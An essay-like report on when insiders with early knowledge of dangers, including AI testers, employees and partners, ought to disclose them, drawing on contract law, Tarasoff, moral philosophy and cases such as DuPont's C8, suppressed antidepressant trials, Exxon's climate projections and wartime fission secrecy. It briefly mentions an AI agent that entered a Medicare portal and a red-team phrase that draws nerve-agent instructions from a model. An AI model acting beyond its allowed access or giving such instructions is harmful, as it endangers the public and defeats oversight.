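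A second difficulty is that some information is expensive to get but of little use to society. Economists distinguish productive information, which helps people create wealth, from redistributive information, which only helps one person gain at another's expense. *Mistake in Contract* explains that, with this distinction added to Kronman's, the law should require people to disclose redistributive information even if they acquired it deliberately. Organ's news fits the redistributive category fairly well, because the handbill would have told everyone within hours and his early purchase did not give New Orleans any more tobacco.

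Courts also don't behave as Kronman's theory predicts. *Common-Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission* (Zeiler and Krawiec, 2005) analysed 466 decisions covering more than 200 years. Judges were no more likely to require disclosure of casually acquired information than of deliberately sought information. Unequal access alone made no significant difference either, but judges were significantly more likely to require disclosure when the information was casually acquired and access was unequal. The results count against Kronman's distinction as a description of what courts do, but leave open whether courts should adopt it.

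In *Legal Secrets*, Scheppele asks what rules people would have agreed to in advance, and rejects the idea that judges try to maximise efficiency. She distinguishes secrets that the other party suspects from secrets they don't suspect at all. Girault suspected enough to ask for news. A person who has never heard of a model cannot ask about it, so they have more reason to want a rule that protects them.

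Kronman's argument helps distinguish a company's claims from an employee's. If investing in information earns a right to withhold it, an AI company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has earned that right. An employee who learns the model's release date at a meeting has no similar claim to profit from it, because the information belongs to the company.

Kronman's argument works badly for dangers, because the company that tested its model most thoroughly would have the best claim to hide the results. Kronman was writing about bargains, so this is not a fair objection to him, but a company could similarly argue that compulsory disclosure would discourage testing. The law can address that worry by holding manufacturers responsible for dangers they should have discovered as well as those they did, so that they gain little by not testing.

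### When silence puts someone in danger

Manufacturers often have a legal "duty to warn", as Craswell (2006) notes, and it can apply no matter how much they spent to learn of the danger. American common law generally imposes no such duty on strangers. A passer-by who sees someone walking towards a cliff usually has no legal duty to warn them. Courts make exceptions for particular roles and relationships. The lawyer Babcock lists landowners and people responsible for controlling others among those with a legal duty to act.

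*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1976, is the best-known case about a duty to warn. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, decided he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

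The psychologist had no relationship with Tarasoff, but the court held that his relationship with Poddar was enough to create a duty to protect her. A therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone, or who should conclude it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The duty is broader than the phrase "duty to warn" suggests, and a warning is not always necessary.

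Justice William Clark dissented. He argued that fewer patients would seek treatment or speak honestly if they couldn't trust their therapist to keep their secrets. Fewer dangerous people would then be treated, and the duty could increase violence. The majority thought a definite threat to someone's life outweighed this possibility.

The same court limited the duty in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the whole neighbourhood, partly because it doubted that a general warning would do much good.

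Cases involving AI models are usually closer to Thompson than to Tarasoff, because insiders rarely know who will get hurt. But this difference matters less morally than it did legally, because parents could do little with a warning that some offender might harm some child, whereas a company warned that a model it uses is faulty can switch it off.

Roles create stronger duties mainly when people control the source of a danger or when others rely on them to look out for it. An AI company controls its model and invites customers to rely on it. A contracted tester does not control the model, but her job is to look for danger. Some professions add their own rules. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, requires members to put public safety first. A partner company that happens to notice a danger has a weaker duty, closer to a passer-by's, unless it resells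 the model to its own customers.

### Can a promise bind someone to silence?

The philosopher Sissela Bok defines secrecy as intentional concealment in her book *Secrets* (1982). She thinks lying always needs a justification, but she does not think secrecy is wrong in itself, because people need some of it to protect their plans, property and private lives. She is much more suspicious of secrecy that comes with power over others, because the people affected cannot check how that power is used.

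Bok gives four grounds for keeping confidences. People should control their personal information, relationships depend on shared secrets, a promise creates its own obligation, and society benefits when people can safely seek help from doctors, lawyers and priests. She argues that preventing serious harm to innocent people can outweigh all four together.

The first two grounds give an AI company little support, since it has no private life and its relationship with a tester is mostly commercial. The tester's promise still counts, and so does a version of the fourth ground, since companies can show unfinished models only to testers they trust to be discreet.

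In *Whether a man is bound to give evidence*, Aquinas writes that a person must reveal some secrets as soon as he learns them, including those that threaten the community or involve grave injury to someone. A promise of secrecy does not remove this duty, because keeping the promise would break faith with someone else. The only exception is what a priest hears in confession. Where there is no duty to reveal a secret, a person who has promised to keep it must do so even if a superior orders him to speak.

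Cicero also thought that some promises stop being binding. If a man leaves his sword with a friend and asks for it back while insane, the friend should not return it. The friend's decision is easier than a tester's, because the friend can see that the man is insane. A tester may be wrong about the danger, or may not know that the company is already fixing the fault.

There is a good case for holding testers to their NDAs. They signed knowing they might find something alarming, since this was the purpose of the work. If every alarming discovery released them from their NDAs, companies would let in fewer testers and show them less, and dangerous faults would go unnoticed. Clark makes the same argument about patients.

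These are strong reasons to tell the company first, give it time to act, and reveal no more than necessary. They don't justify permanent silence about a serious danger that the company refuses to address. The people in danger did not sign the NDA, and an agreement between the signer and the company cannot cancel a duty the signer owes to those people. Philosophers who write about whistleblowing disagree about how certain a person must be before disclosing a danger outside the company, but few think a contract alone determines whether to disclose it.

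### Five questions

The considerations above suggest five questions for anyone with early access:

1. How grave and how likely is the harm? Aquinas demands disclosure of poisonous food but not of a coming fall in price, and the Tarasoff ruling requires a serious danger of violence.
2. Can the uninformed act on the news? Tarasoff could have gone into hiding, and the Rhodians could have waited for cheaper grain. The neighbours in Thompson could have done much less.
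3. How did the insider obtain the knowledge? Deliberate investment supports a claim to silence about commercial facts, but gives little support to silence about danger.
4. What did the insider promise? A promise can settle a minor case and affects how someone should disclose in a serious one.
5. Would disclosure itself do harm? Some true information is an information hazard, and even a harmless fact may frighten people for no good reason.

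Multiplying the answers to the first two questions gives the amount of harm a warning would prevent on average. This is p × H × r, where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size and r is the share of it that people could avoid if they knew. If nobody can do anything about a danger, however terrible, r is 0 and a warning would prevent nothing, though someone like Antipater might still say that people have a right to hear of it.

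The answers to the other three questions have no common unit, so the test cannot produce a score. An investment or a promise should count for less as p × H × r grows. Harm from disclosure counts directly against speaking, but often only against telling the public, and someone who cannot safely do that may still be able to tell a regulator.

#### An employee who knows a release date

Suppose an employee knows her company will release a much better model on 14 March. In February, a friend who runs a small design firm mentions that he is about to pay in advance for a year of the current model.

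The harm is likely but small, and the friend could avoid it by waiting. The employee learned the date at work and had promised to keep it secret. Telling one friend might do no damage, but if employees generally did so, competitors would soon know the date. Insider-trading law could be another reason for caution. She has no duty to tell him and should keep her promise, which even a heavy hint would break.

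The company is in a different position if it is the one taking the friend's money, because it then profits from his ignorance, which Cicero condemned. It could solve the problem without revealing the date by giving recent customers a refund or a free upgrade. If he asks whether a better model is coming, its sales staff may decline to answer, but may not tell him nothing is planned.

#### A tester who finds a dangerous fault

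A red-teamer working under an NDA finds that when a pharmacist enters a child's weight, a model sometimes mistakes pounds for kilograms and recommends a dose 2.2 times too large. This happens in one prescription in 200. Next month a pharmacy chain will start using the model for 10,000 children's prescriptions a month.

The fault would cause 50 overdoses a month (10,000 ÷ 200). If pharmacists who knew about it would catch nine out of ten, a warning would prevent 45 of them. The company paid for the test, but it did so to find dangers like this one, so silence would defeat the test's purpose. The information would also be of little use to an attacker.

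The tester should tell the company first, in enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the fault. If they fix it before the launch, she doesn't need to tell anyone else. If the company goes ahead without a fix or a warning, she should tell the pharmacies or a regulator, despite the NDA. The company controls the model, so it must fix the fault or warn the pharmacies, whatever its contract with the tester says.

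The answer changes if the tester finds a phrase that makes the model explain how to produce a nerve agent. The possible harm is far greater, but knowing the phrase wouldn't help the public protect itself, and an attacker could use it. The tester should tell the company and, if it does nothing, a government body that can keep the details secret.

#### A partner who sees that a model will replace a trade

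A publisher of technical manuals has early access to a model that translates as well as its freelance translators, for a fraction of the price. The developer will release it in six months. Meanwhile, a local college is enrolling students on a two-year course in technical translation.

Losing a livelihood is a grave harm, but the publisher doesn't know how likely it is. It has tested the model on its own manuals, not on legal contracts or hospital leaflets. A student could choose another course, while a 55-year-old translator could do little in six months except save money. The publisher spent staff time on its tests and agreed to an embargo. A public warning would reveal the developer's plans and might scare people away from work that will survive.

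The publisher probably has no duty to warn the whole trade, but it owes more to the freelancers it deals with. If it persuaded one of them to turn down other clients by promising her two years of steady work, it would be leading her into a loss, much as Antipater said the man selling the house did to his buyer. It can avoid this without breaking the embargo by not making the promise.

The developer has more evidence because it hears from many partners, and it will profit from replacing the translators. It could also publish a general warning that translation will probably be affected soon, without giving a date or describing the model.

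### Where the theories disagree

None of these thinkers considered an AI model, so the table extends their reasoning to the three cases.

| | The release date | The dosing fault | The translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diogenes | Silence is permissible | Speak if the law requires it | Silence is permissible |
| Cicero | The company must tell customers if it profits from their ignorance | The company must tell | Anyone who profits from the translators' ignorance must tell |
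| Aquinas | Telling is generous but not a duty | Telling is a duty | Telling is generous but not a duty |
| Kronman | The company may keep its plans secret | Outside his theory, which concerns bargains | A partner that paid to find out may keep quiet |
| Tarasoff ruling | No duty, since nobody is in physical danger | Reasonable care, at least by the company | No duty, since nobody is in physical danger |

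The dosing fault causes little disagreement, though Diogenes would leave the matter to the law. The translators' case is harder. Aquinas distinguishes goods that are already defective from goods that will merely be worth less later. The college's course teaches what it claims to, so it resembles the merchant's wheat. But people take a two-year course almost entirely for what it will be worth afterwards, so if the college knew that the work was about to disappear, its silence would be closer to hiding rotten timber. A year's subscription to an old model is more like the wheat, because the customer can use it from the first day.

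Diogenes and Antipater would disagree about whether the translators have any claim on what the publisher knows. Diogenes has the stronger argument if the duty has no limit, because almost every useful invention costs somebody money, and no business could warn everyone its discoveries might hurt. Pothier's conditions limit the duty. The translators' loss may be large and will come soon, but the publisher cannot be certain of it from tests on its own manuals. The developer might be certain once dozens of partners have reported the same result.

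## What happened when companies knew of a danger before the public did?

The faulty dosing model in the previous section was hypothetical, but chemical, drug and oil companies have faced the same choice over real products. Some stayed silent for decades, and the public learned what they knew from lawsuits, regulators' files and old company documents.

### DuPont and C8

In 1951 DuPont began using a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. C8 belongs to the PFAS family of chemicals, which hardly break down in nature. The human body takes more than four years to get rid of half of any dose it absorbs.

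*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal documents from DuPont and its supplier 3M with the published research of the time. In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist found that materials used to make Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and recommended handling them "with extreme care". A 1970 company document described C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, as highly toxic when inhaled. In the early 1980s DuPont looked at eight pregnancies among its workers. Two of the babies had eye or facial defects, and a third had C8 in its umbilical cord blood.

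DuPont moved women away from C8, but in 1981 it told its staff that it knew of no evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects among their children. The statement was narrowly defensible, because two birth defects in eight pregnancies cannot establish a cause. But it left out those two cases, which any pregnant worker would have wanted to know about.

By 1987 DuPont also knew that tap water in homes near the plant exceeded the company's own limit for C8 of one part per billion. It confirmed the finding in 1988 and 1991 but did not report it to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to EPA's memorandum on the case. In 1997 EPA asked for all known toxicological information about C8, and DuPont replied without mentioning the umbilical cord result.

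Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont, obtained the documents through the courts and sent copies to EPA on 6 March 2001. A later settlement paid for a panel of scientists. Starting in 2011, the panel linked C8 to kidney and testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Injury claims from more than 3,500 people cost $670.7 million.

The panel found no probable link to birth defects, so the cases that worried DuPont in 1981 may have been a coincidence. They were still worth reporting, because outside scientists who followed them up might have found the other harms much sooner.

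Gaber and her colleagues worked from a small set of documents that Bilott had gathered for his lawsuits, so they may have missed evidence in the companies' favour. The companies also made some of what they knew public. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a study showing that fluorochemicals were building up in workers' blood, though he concluded they were doing no harm.

### The duty to report a substantial risk

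DuPont stayed silent even though the law already required companies to report such dangers. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in force since January 1977, requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to immediately tell EPA about information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment.

EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e)* guidance (2003) interprets the duty to report a chemical's risks "immediately" as within 30 days, or by telephone at once in an emergency such as a dangerous spill. A company must not wait for conclusive proof, but its evidence should reliably connect the effect to the chemical. It may not weigh the risk against the chemical's economic benefits. The duty also covers chemicals that a company makes only for product research and development.

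Employees also have this duty to report if they can understand what the information means. EPA lets them meet it by reporting internally, provided the company has a proper procedure. The company must then tell the employee in writing whether it passed the report on to EPA. If it did not, it must also tell her that she has a legally protected right to go to EPA herself.

EPA brought its case against DuPont in 2004 and settled it in December 2005. Seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e), according to EPA (2005). DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. It admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

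The maximum penalty was far higher. DuPont had held the umbilical cord result for 7,204 days before EPA received it. At $25,000 a day until January 1997 and $27,500 a day after that, the penalty on this one count could have reached $183.8 million:

(5,709 × $25,000) + (1,495 × $27,500) = $183,837,500

EPA's lawyers doubted that they could get this much. DuPont planned to argue that the human result only confirmed what EPA already knew from similar animal results the company had submitted. If a judge had agreed that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, EPA's policy would have divided the sum by 30, leaving about $6.1 million. A five-year time limit might have reduced the penalty or ruled it out. EPA had also confused the water count by running an amnesty for late reports in the 1990s, and the judge complained that she could not understand the amnesty's terms.

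The penalty was the largest that EPA had ever obtained without going to court, but DuPont was earning about $1 billion a year from C8-related products. EPA noted in a memorandum that companies sent in significantly more reports after it filed the case. That is encouraging, but the memorandum gives no figures, and EPA wrote it to justify the settlement.

Rules on the chemical itself came much later. US manufacturers had stopped using C8 by the end of 2015, and in 2024 EPA limited it in drinking water to four parts per trillion. DuPont's internal limit, which the tap water exceeded in the 1980s, was 250 times as high.

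### Antidepressant trials

Drug companies have to give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of their trials before they can sell a new drug, but doctors mostly learn about drugs from medical journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) checked whether the results in the journals matched those the FDA had.

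Turner and his colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. Companies tell the FDA in advance which result will decide whether a trial has succeeded, so they cannot choose a more flattering one afterwards. The researchers then searched for a published report of each trial and compared its conclusion with the FDA's.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
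|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published report would have thought 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded (48 of 51), but by the FDA's count 51 per cent had (38 of 74). The published reports also made the drugs' average benefit over a placebo look about a third larger than it was.

Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and his colleagues combined all its trials. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them, but the effect on doctors and patients was the same either way.

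The EPA could not act on the C8 results because DuPont had not sent them. The FDA did have the antidepressant results, but that did little to help a doctor choosing between a drug and talking therapy. A duty to inform a regulator therefore doesn't guarantee that the public will learn anything.

The remedy was to make companies register trials publicly at the start, so outsiders could notice if results never appeared. Congress ordered a register in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but the law covered only serious diseases and many companies ignored it. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed trials in which its antidepressant Paxil did not help children and increased suicidal thinking. The company settled for $2.5 million without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to publish its trial results online.

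A month later, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish trials that had not been registered at the start. This worked because researchers want to be published. In 2007 Congress extended registration to most drug trials after the earliest stage and required many of them to post results within a year of finishing.

In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under US law. Only 41 per cent had reported on time, and 64 per cent had reported at all. Drug companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. The FDA could fine offenders more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone when the study was published.

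Publication has nevertheless improved. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones, compared with three of 36 negative trials in the first study. Registration probably helped, but journals and companies also changed in other ways over those years, partly because the first study had embarrassed them.

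### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's early knowledge of climate change was a forecast. In 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, told senior managers that burning fossil fuels was probably changing the climate. In 1982 the company sent its managers a report that included a graph of expected warming, and told them not to distribute the report outside Exxon.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared every known projection in internal documents and scientific papers by ExxonMobil's scientists from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. One version of the test covered only the rate of warming, and another allowed for the fact that nobody in 1980 knew how much carbon dioxide the world would emit.

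Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections proved accurate, depending on the test. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C. Supran and his colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 per cent is perfect and zero is no better than assuming temperatures would not change. The company's projections averaged 72 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

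Meanwhile, company executives publicly disparaged such forecasts. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections relied on unproven models or sheer speculation.

The public learned about the internal documents in 2015, from investigations by InsideClimate News and by Columbia University journalists working with the Los Angeles Times. ExxonMobil responded to the 2023 study much as it had to earlier ones, saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions and that critics were presenting honest internal debates as a disinformation campaign. It also pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors and praised its employees. But that case was about how the company had accounted for the future costs of climate rules, and the judge wrote that he was not absolving ExxonMobil of responsibility for climate change.

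A better defence of Exxon is that its scientists published much of their work in journals. Some of the projections in its files came from outside researchers, and its own forecasts closely matched those of academic and government scientists. Anyone who wanted a good climate forecast in 1985 could find one without Exxon's help. The main complaint is therefore that the company told the public to distrust a conclusion its own scientists had reached, which is more serious than keeping quiet.

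No general duty to report climate risks followed. American states and cities have sued oil companies for deceiving the public. In 2024, the US securities regulator adopted a rule on disclosing climate risks to investors. It suspended the rule when opponents went to court, and stopped defending it in 2025.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has done better at getting people to disclose danger. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a routine way to warn TWA's.

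In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. It has received more than two million. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details, send out alerts about urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database.

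If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the mistake some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found to have broken a rule in the past five years.

The pilot reporting system works because reporting is safer for pilots than staying silent, and because they can see that other crews use what they report. They also face the same dangers when they fly. DuPont's managers, by contrast, had little to gain from reporting the tap water results and faced lawsuits if they did.

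NASA can't check most voluntary reports, and it can't use them to calculate how often a mistake happens, because nobody knows how many pilots never report. Airlines and pilots must therefore still report accidents and serious incidents under separate rules.

### Measured harms and forecasts

DuPont had measured C8 in people's tap water, and the drug companies had finished their trials, but people with early access to an AI model often have only a forecast, such as that it will help criminals or put translators out of work. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) report in *Catastrophic Liability* that researchers disagree about how closely AI rules should follow those of older dangerous industries. Kierans and colleagues favour choosing a different regulatory model for each type of harm. Stix and colleagues think chemicals, pesticides and dangerous germs are the closest matches, because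 their harms can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly.

Some early knowledge about AI is as reliable as DuPont's was. OpenAI's agent did enter the Medicare portal, and a test that finds one wrong dose in 200 is a measurement even if no patient has taken the medicine. Section 8(e) is a good model for these cases because it requires companies to report reliable evidence without waiting for proof, and it can apply before a product goes on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that AI rules, by contrast, mostly take effect when a company releases a model, whereas drug companies must report to the FDA before and during testing.

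But the 30-day deadline is too slow for AI. OpenAI's known delay of 29 days in the Medicare case would have just met it. A month is most of the six-week lead that Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview, though it is short compared with the 20 years that DuPont kept its results to itself. EPA's emergency rule, which requires a telephone call as soon as a company knows, suits intrusions better.

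Requiring companies to report forecasts would be harder. When EPA consulted on its guidance, chemical companies objected to reporting contamination that only "may" present a risk. Their objection was reasonable, and it is stronger for AI, where engineers constantly speculate about what the next model will do. A regulator that received all these guesses could easily miss the important ones.

A duty to report forecasts might also discourage companies from making them. Kierans and his colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The EPA guards against this by treating a company as having any information that a prudent company in its position would have. This works when there is a standard test that the company should have run, but less well for forecasts, because experts disagree about what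 a prudent forecaster would predict.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Under it, a company could keep a forecast to itself but could not tell the public the opposite of what it believes. Exxon would have broken this rule, and a court could have decided so by comparing the company's internal documents with its public statements, without knowing whether the forecast was right. The rule matters more for AI than for the climate, because outside scientists could build their own climate models but cannot test an AI system they have no access to.

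Registration also suits AI, because readers of a system card can't see which tests the developer left out. If developers had to register important safety tests before running them, outsiders would notice when a result wasn't published, and a regulator could keep any details that might help an attacker confidential. But a register wouldn't cover what people discover by accident, such as the Khan Academy team's realisation that pupils could use GPT-4 to cheat.

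Confidential reporting would be harder to copy in AI. NASA can hide a pilot's identity because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, many of whom make similar mistakes. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and a description of an unreleased model's behavior might point to one small team. Removing names would not be enough, so an AI version would need to protect employees whose managers can guess who they are.

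## What happened when insiders kept a discovery secret to prevent harm?

DuPont and Exxon kept quiet about dangers to protect their businesses. Scientists and engineers have also kept discoveries secret because they thought publishing them would get other people hurt.

Their best argument for secrecy is that they can publish a discovery later but can't take back a publication. Attackers can also often move faster than defenders. A thief can use a newly published flaw in a bank's software the same afternoon, while the bank may need weeks to repair it. The argument is weaker if others are about to make the same discovery, because silence then gains little time and leaves potential victims unprepared.

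### Recipes, ideas and proof that something is possible

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm, and several of them apply to AI.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or a phrase that makes a model explain how to produce a nerve agent. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Andrew White's discovery that GPT-4 became more dangerous when connected to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers could be an idea hazard, because a skilled chemist might not need any more detail than that.

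Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed. An AI developer who hears that a rival's model can break into operating systems unaided learns that such research is worth funding. This kind of news is the hardest to handle because the public needs it too. People won't prepare for an attack they think is impossible, although they can defend their computers without knowing how to carry one out.

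Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include the risk that a firm will lose its trade secrets to a competitor, so an AI company could truthfully apply the term to its launch plans. Calling something an information hazard therefore doesn't show that keeping it secret is justified. Bostrom thinks the best response to a hazard is often to ignore it, and he warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

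### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one. In 1933 he realised that if a neutron, a particle found in the nuclei of atoms, could make an atom release two more, the process might spread in a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and suspected he wanted to make money from the patent.

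In January 1939, news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later said that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions against it.

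On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival team in Paris, that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Fermi also wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but had agreed to hold back their papers. On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan. So did the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, though he doubted it would work.

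Joliot refused to join the pact. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. He worried that his team might struggle to raise money for nuclear power if others published first. He also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. His reasons were sensible at the time, because physicists thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away, if it was possible at all.

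On 22 April *Nature* published his team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office about it, and a British physicist decided to warn his government. Both countries soon had official research programmes.

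American physicists did agree to secrecy a year later, after Germany had invaded France. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee showed sensitive papers only to a limited group. Breit said he expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had no established reputation. The government had declined to organise any of this and told the physicists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

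#### The graphite measurement

One of the secrets was about graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

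German physicists later tested graphite, decided it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. Physicists measure neutron absorption in millibarns, and a low figure is better for a reactor. Fermi's figure for carbon was 3.0, close to the modern one of about 3.2, though Park and his colleagues think he got it largely through lucky errors. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got 7.5, just under a colleague's calculated limit of 7.8 for a reactor.

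Bothe's graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany lacked access to the unusually pure raw material that American manufacturers could get from a Pennsylvania oil company.

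Germany also had a figure like Fermi's, because Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3.0 millibarns in 1939. An American measurement might have made the Germans take his prediction more seriously and look harder for pure graphite, but they would still have needed to find some. *New report* (2015), by the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, similarly concludes that Szilard's whole campaign probably slowed the German project but may not have made much difference, because the project was far behind for other reasons.

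#### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. He had started work on it in 1944 without knowing whether it would be published. Supporters of openness wanted the public to understand the new weapon. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth writes that the officials in charge of secrecy wanted a report too, because so many people knew about the project that leaks were inevitable, and an official account would limit what others could reveal.

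A reviewer checked every paragraph of Smyth's report against written criteria. Smyth left out details that would help a bomb-maker but add little to public understanding, such as the design of the barriers used to separate uranium. He thought the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important secret, that an atomic bomb could be made, and that other countries gained far more from knowing this than from his report or from spies. Smyth was defending his own work, but he pointed out that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb quickly even though the United States had published nothing official about how to do it.

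The report helped Americans debate who should control atomic energy, but only after their government had used the bomb twice. The physicists had begun keeping secrets because they feared a German bomb, but the secrecy lasted another three months after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Bostrom notes that Richard Feynman later thought he had failed morally by not reconsidering his work on the bomb once Germany could be defeated without it.

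### The secret in an encryption standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages sent between cash machines and its computers. IBM's work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the cipher in full, but IBM did not explain some of its design choices because it was hiding a method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis.

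The attacker gets a machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a way he has chosen. The cipher combines each message with a secret key, k, using an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of binary digits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Since both messages, a and b, meet the same key, it cancels out when the attacker compares them:

(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

He can therefore predict how the difference is likely to change as the messages pass through the cipher's lookup tables, even without knowing the key. When a pair of encrypted messages shows the difference he predicted, he can work out parts of the key.

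Coppersmith (1994), a member of IBM's team, reports in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, by 1974 and chose DES's lookup tables to resist it. Academics later estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreakers, IBM kept the method secret because it worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have reduced America's advantage over other countries.

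Outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables so that it could read people's messages. In 1977 IBM told critics only that the NSA had asked it not to discuss certain sensitive information. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated and concluded in an unclassified summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), that the NSA had not tampered with the design. But it also found that the NSA had indirectly helped with the tables and had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. The summary did not explain the method of attack, and Coppersmith was still trying to dispel the suspicion 16 years later.

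Critics could examine the length of the DES key, and they warned correctly that it was short enough for a fast enough computer to try every possibility. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key in less than three days. But the critics were wrong about the tables in DES, whose design IBM had refused to explain.

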